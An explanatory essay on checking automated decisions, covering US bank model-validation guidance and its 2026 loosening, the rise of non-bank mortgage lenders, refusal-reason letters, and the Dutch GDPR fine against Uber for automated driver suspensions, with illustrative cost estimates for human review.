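In April 2011 two bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on the harm that a wrong or misused model can do to a bank. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017. The guidance covers any method that turns data into quantitative estimates, including models that a bank buys from a vendor.

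The guiding principle of the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is "effective challenge". This means that someone who understands the model, has no stake in its approval and has enough influence to get it changed should look for its faults. Developers may do some of this validation, but an independent person has to review their work critically.

Suppose the part-time cook applies to an American bank for a mortgage, and the bank's model treats pay that arrives every four weeks as irregular income. The validator first examines the model's design, asking why the developers chose each variable and what evidence supports it. The validator then monitors whether staff use the model as intended and whether it still suits the bank's customers. The validator also compares the model's predictions with what borrowers did. If the model predicted that 6% of borrowers with irregular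 income would default and only 2% did, the bank should correct the model. Banks were to review each model at least once a year.

The comparison with real outcomes covers only the people the bank approved, because the bank never learns whether those it rejected would have repaid. If the model rejects almost everyone on four-weekly pay, there may be too few repayments to reveal the mistake. The guidance is also mainly about the bank's own losses, so the cook benefits only if the validator questions the design.

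The guidance applies only to banking organisations that these agencies supervise, so it does not cover non-bank lenders. Quicken Loans, for example, took no deposits and sold the mortgages it made. State licensing authorities and consumer regulators oversee such companies. The companies may validate their models, but bank examiners do not review the results.

### The guidance loses its force in 2026

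The three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still describes effective challenge and the same parts of validation, but it gives banks much more freedom over how to carry them out.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
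| Validators | Generally staff who neither build nor use the model | Experts with "sufficient independence", in any organisational structure |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose and method |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for a newcomer to understand the model | "Adequate" |
| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Outside the guidance |

A bank with an urgent business need may now use a model before anyone has validated it, if the bank takes extra care. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds that failing to follow the guidance will not "alone" bring supervisory criticism. Supervisors can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or endangers itself.

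The old guidance was never law, but banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on it, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). A supervisor who can't criticise a bank for skipping validation has little means of making a reluctant bank fund it, so a verifiability requirement has in effect become advice.

The agencies did not say they were helping banks catch up with non-bank lenders. The new text describes models as essential to banks' competitiveness, but only in general terms. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that they need not validate their models every year, and in June 2025 the Federal Reserve stopped examining banks for risks to their reputation. A general preference for lighter supervision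 therefore explains the change at least as well as competition from non-bank lenders. The agencies also planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, so guidance on the excluded systems may follow.

### How non-banks won half the mortgage market

Non-bank lenders made about 30% of new American home loans in 2007 and 50% in 2015. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) estimated how much of this growth came from regulation and how much from technology. They used records of the vast majority of mortgage applications, along with loan data from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. They classified the main lenders by hand, counting a non-bank as "fintech" if almost the whole application took place online with no employee involved. Fintech lenders' share of the market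 rose from about 3% to 12%.

To isolate the effect of regulation, the economists compared counties. Many banks hold contracts that pay them fees for collecting mortgage payments on behalf of investors. New rules limited how much of these contracts' value banks could count towards the capital that regulators require. The rules were the same everywhere but were most restrictive in counties whose banks held many of these contracts. Non-banks gained most in those counties, as expected if regulation was pushing borrowers towards them. The jump came in 2013, the year the Federal Reserve finalised the rules.

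The same method worked for three other burdens. For each burden, the table gives the extra gain in non-banks' market share in a county one standard deviation more exposed to it. The average gain was about 20 percentage points.

| Burden on banks | Extra gain for non-banks, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Building up more capital | 3.4 |
| Lawsuits over conduct around the financial crisis | 2.0 |
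| New limits on payment-collection contracts | 1.9 |
| Closure of a lenient regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision | 1.2 |

These comparisons can't show how much of the national growth was due to regulation. For that, Buchak and colleagues used a model in which borrowers weigh interest rates against quality of service. For banks and non-banks that don't operate mainly online, it implies

*B*/*N* = *g* × (*b*/*n*) × e^(*q* − *ar*)

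*B* and *N* are the market shares of the two groups, and *b* and *n* are the numbers of lenders in them. *q* is the banks' advantage in service, *r* is how much higher their interest rates are, and *a* is borrowers' sensitivity to price. *g* is the fraction of borrowers that regulation lets banks serve, set to 1 for 2008. If banks had twice the other group's share in 2008 and an equal share later, and everything else on the right side of the equation stayed the same, then *g* must have fallen to one half.

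On this basis, Buchak and colleagues attribute about 60% of non-banks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology, or roughly 12 and 6 of the 20 percentage points. The split is approximate. Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* gives 55% and 35% from an earlier draft. Nobody observed *g* directly, and the economists assumed that the difference in service between banks and offline non-banks stayed constant. If banks withdrew because of bad publicity or their own caution after the crisis, the regulation share would include that effect too. The county comparisons make regulation a credible cause but don't confirm the 60% figure.

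### How much of that was validation?

Buchak and colleagues measured bank regulation as a whole, not the duty to validate models. Their county comparisons can't isolate that duty because SR 11-7 reached banks across the country at once. The closure of the lenient regulator comes closest to isolating it, because its lenders moved to stricter supervisors, who probably also examined their models more closely. Among the four burdens, that closure had the smallest effect on market share, and even this effect includes everything the new supervisors did.

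An invented example suggests that validation costs a large bank little per loan. If a bank makes 50,000 mortgages a year and employs ten validators at $200,000 each, validation costs $2 million a year, or $40 per mortgage. Offline non-banks charged about 0.03 percentage points less than banks, which saves a borrower $60 a year on a $200,000 loan, so validation would cost less than one year of that small difference. A bank with one validator and 500 mortgages, however, would pay $400 per loan. That is a good argument for exempting small banks, though several could share a validator or buy a model that someone else has checked.

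Fintech lenders attracted borrowers even though they charged 0.13 percentage points more than banks, or $260 a year on the same loan. Borrowers were apparently paying for convenience. Buchak and colleagues cite research by Andreas Fuster and others, who found that fintech lenders processed applications about 20% faster. A check that delays each application could therefore drive away more of a bank's customers than one that only adds to its expenses. Validation, like other testing before launch, need not delay applications.

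Fear of supervisors may have held banks back in another way. Buchak and colleagues found no fintech lenders among the largest banks. Senior bankers told them that banks were hesitant to automate lending because of old computer systems and worry about regulatory scrutiny after the "robo-signing" scandals, in which employees signed foreclosure documents without checking them. These are only some bankers' accounts, but they fit the claim that scrutiny slows the adoption of automated decisions.

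Non-banks also had advantages unrelated to checking. By 2015 nearly 80% of fintech lenders' loans had some form of government backing. Lenders of all types held the mortgages they sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for only about 40 days on average, and non-banks sold theirs about nine days sooner than banks. A lender that sells a loan this quickly bears little of the loss if the borrower defaults, so it has less reason to check its model voluntarily. Even so, non-banks' borrowers in this part of the market were only 0.02 percentage points more likely than banks' borrowers to fall seriously behind within two years. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's own conditions may have kept out the weakest loans. They could use the same leverage to require validated models from every lender that sells to them, including many that bank supervisors can't reach.

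Later work gives more weight to the market where lenders sell their loans. In a paper first titled *The Limits of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that disruptions in that market, such as central-bank purchases, affect lending much more than changes in capital requirements do. Seru (2019), an author of both papers, argued in a lecture that regulators should analyse a policy's effects on banks and non-banks together. For model validation, regulators would then ask whether a rule improves lending decisions or just moves them to lenders who don't have to follow it.

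### The refusal letter that every lender must send

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, another American verifiability requirement, applies to both groups. It requires anyone who regularly grants credit to give refused applicants specific reasons. A lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision, and must either include the main reasons for a refusal or say how to get them. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

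A bank and an online lender that refuse the cook because of irregular income must therefore both give that reason. The cook can then send payslips showing that the same employer pays every four weeks. Neither lender can legally save money by dropping the explanation, so the duty gives neither a competitive advantage. A lender with an opaque model may need to do more work to identify the real reasons, but it chose that model, and its competitors face the same choice.

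Enforcement of the duty isn't perfectly equal. Examiners visit banks regularly, so a non-bank that sends vague letters may be less likely to get caught. But applicants can sue either kind of lender, which reduces the difference. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976, and automated credit scoring has since become normal across the industry. The duty didn't prevent automation, although it may have influenced which models lenders chose.

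The letter is less useful to someone who accepts an expensive loan, because that person hasn't been refused. Buchak and colleagues found that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained nearly 25% of the variation in interest rates at offline non-banks, but less than 16% at fintech lenders. This suggests that fintech lenders use other information, which would make it harder for their customers to work out why they pay a given rate.

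### Drivers suspended by software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to let software alone make a significant decision about a person only if the person explicitly agrees, a contract makes it necessary or a law authorises it. The person can usually have a human review the decision. Britain had the same rules until February 2026. The article applies to lenders, employers and ride-hailing platforms, and it matters more now that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for credit and hiring systems.

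The Uber case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and announced a fine of €824,990,000 on 21 August 2026.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises a decision about incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and deactivated them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The Dutch authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. It also said that Uber had since ended the violations.

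According to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber's systems might suspect fraud if they conclude that a driver took a detour to inflate the fare or accepted a trip without intending to complete it. A closed road can also cause a detour, and a person who looked at the map might have noticed the closure.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". Uber added that its current procedures include human review and a chance to appeal.

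The authority has not published the number of drivers affected. Uber says that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, and argues that the fine is disproportionate to such a small number. But this figure leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, which may have been much more common. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half the legal maximum of 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). It may still be reduced, since courts have annulled, or companies are challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines.

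### What human review would have cost

By a rough estimate, human review would have cost Uber far less than the fine. About 120,000 drivers worked for Uber in Europe, according to *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, the Dutch authority's statement on an earlier case. Suppose, for illustration, that the software flagged every driver once a year for five years, and that an employee costing €40 an hour spent half an hour on each case. At €20 each, the 600,000 reviews would have cost €12 million. If dishonest drivers overcharged customers while waiting for review, at an average cost of €10 per flag, that would add €6 million, for a total of €18 million, or about 2% of the fine.

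The number of flags is unknown, but it would have to be very large to reverse this result. At €20 per review, the money would have paid for 41 million reviews, or more than one a week for every driver. Spending two hours reviewing each of the 126 deactivations in 2021 would have cost about €10,000.

The comparison is unfair to Uber in one respect, because the fine also covers the lack of information and the published summary doesn't give separate amounts. It also relies on hindsight. A company that could save €18 million by skipping review would expect to come out ahead if it put the chance of such a fine below about 1 in 46. European regulators rarely impose fines this large, so a company could have bet on avoiding one.

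The longer a suspension lasted, the more likely a review was worth its cost to society. Suppose a wrongful three-day suspension costs a driver €300. A €20 review that catches every mistake is then worth it if more than about 7% of flags are wrong. For a permanent deactivation that costs the driver €5,000, the threshold is 0.4%. Uber could therefore reasonably argue that some brief suspensions need only a quick review afterwards, but that argument doesn't work for permanent deactivations. Uber itself loses little from a mistake, because another driver usually takes the passenger.

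The fine changes Uber's incentives but doesn't pay the drivers back. The Swiss group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a court ordered Uber to pay a smaller sum, €584,000 in penalties, in October 2023 for not complying with an earlier ruling about automated dismissals.

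### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

Nine months before the fine, the European Commission had proposed giving companies more freedom to automate such decisions. Its data protection bill of November 2025 would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which software may decide alone. A company could claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision, which is hard to defend under current law.

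PPC Land concludes that the Uber case would have looked different under the new text. That is probably true of the suspensions, because Uber could have argued that it needed fast automatic action against fraud to perform its contracts with drivers. But the proposal keeps the right to human intervention, so Uber would still have had to let drivers ask for a person to review their case. It would also still have had to explain the system.

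Review on request helps only people who know they can ask for it. A survey published by the Dutch authority in April 2026 found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know of this right. The authority's draft guidance says that a reviewer must have real power to overrule the software.

The bill was still a proposal when the Dutch authority announced the fine, and it can't take effect unless the European Parliament and the Council approve it. The Commission's change would matter more to people refused a loan or a phone contract than to ride-hailing drivers, because a separate 2024 EU directive gave governments until 2 December 2026 to require that a person make any decision to suspend or close a driver's account.

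The bill is part of the Commission's programme for simpler rules and a more competitive economy, but it would give European companies no obvious advantage at home. Article 22 already applies to American and Asian companies that serve people in the EU, so loosening it would cut their costs too. European companies could gain abroad only if using a single, cheaper procedure in all their markets made them more efficient.

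### When rivals escape the duty

The lender and Uber cases suggest that a firm with a duty to check loses market share when close rivals escape the duty, and loses less when every seller in the market has it. An American borrower can switch from a bank to a non-bank and get nearly the same mortgage at nearly the same price. A European ride-hailing platform that reviews suspensions competes with other platforms that have the same duty. If they all pass on the €20 per driver per year estimated above, passengers will hardly notice the increase.

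A common rule protects careful firms only if somebody enforces it. In the Uber case, the fine came more than eight years after the first incidents. During the period the fine covers, a platform that reviewed its suspensions was paying for reviews that Uber skipped. The disadvantage was probably small at these prices, but it would be much larger for a duty that costs hundreds of euros per decision, and a late fine would not bring back a competitor that had already closed.

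The two cases provide limited evidence for this condition. The mortgage study doesn't isolate the effect of checking, and nobody has shown that Uber gained customers by not checking. The American guidance of April 2026 could provide a better test. If validation was holding banks back, those that now cut it should win back borrowers from non-banks and gain on similar banks that keep validating as before. Researchers would need to know which banks had cut validation, but banks no longer have to show their supervisors that they follow the guidance.
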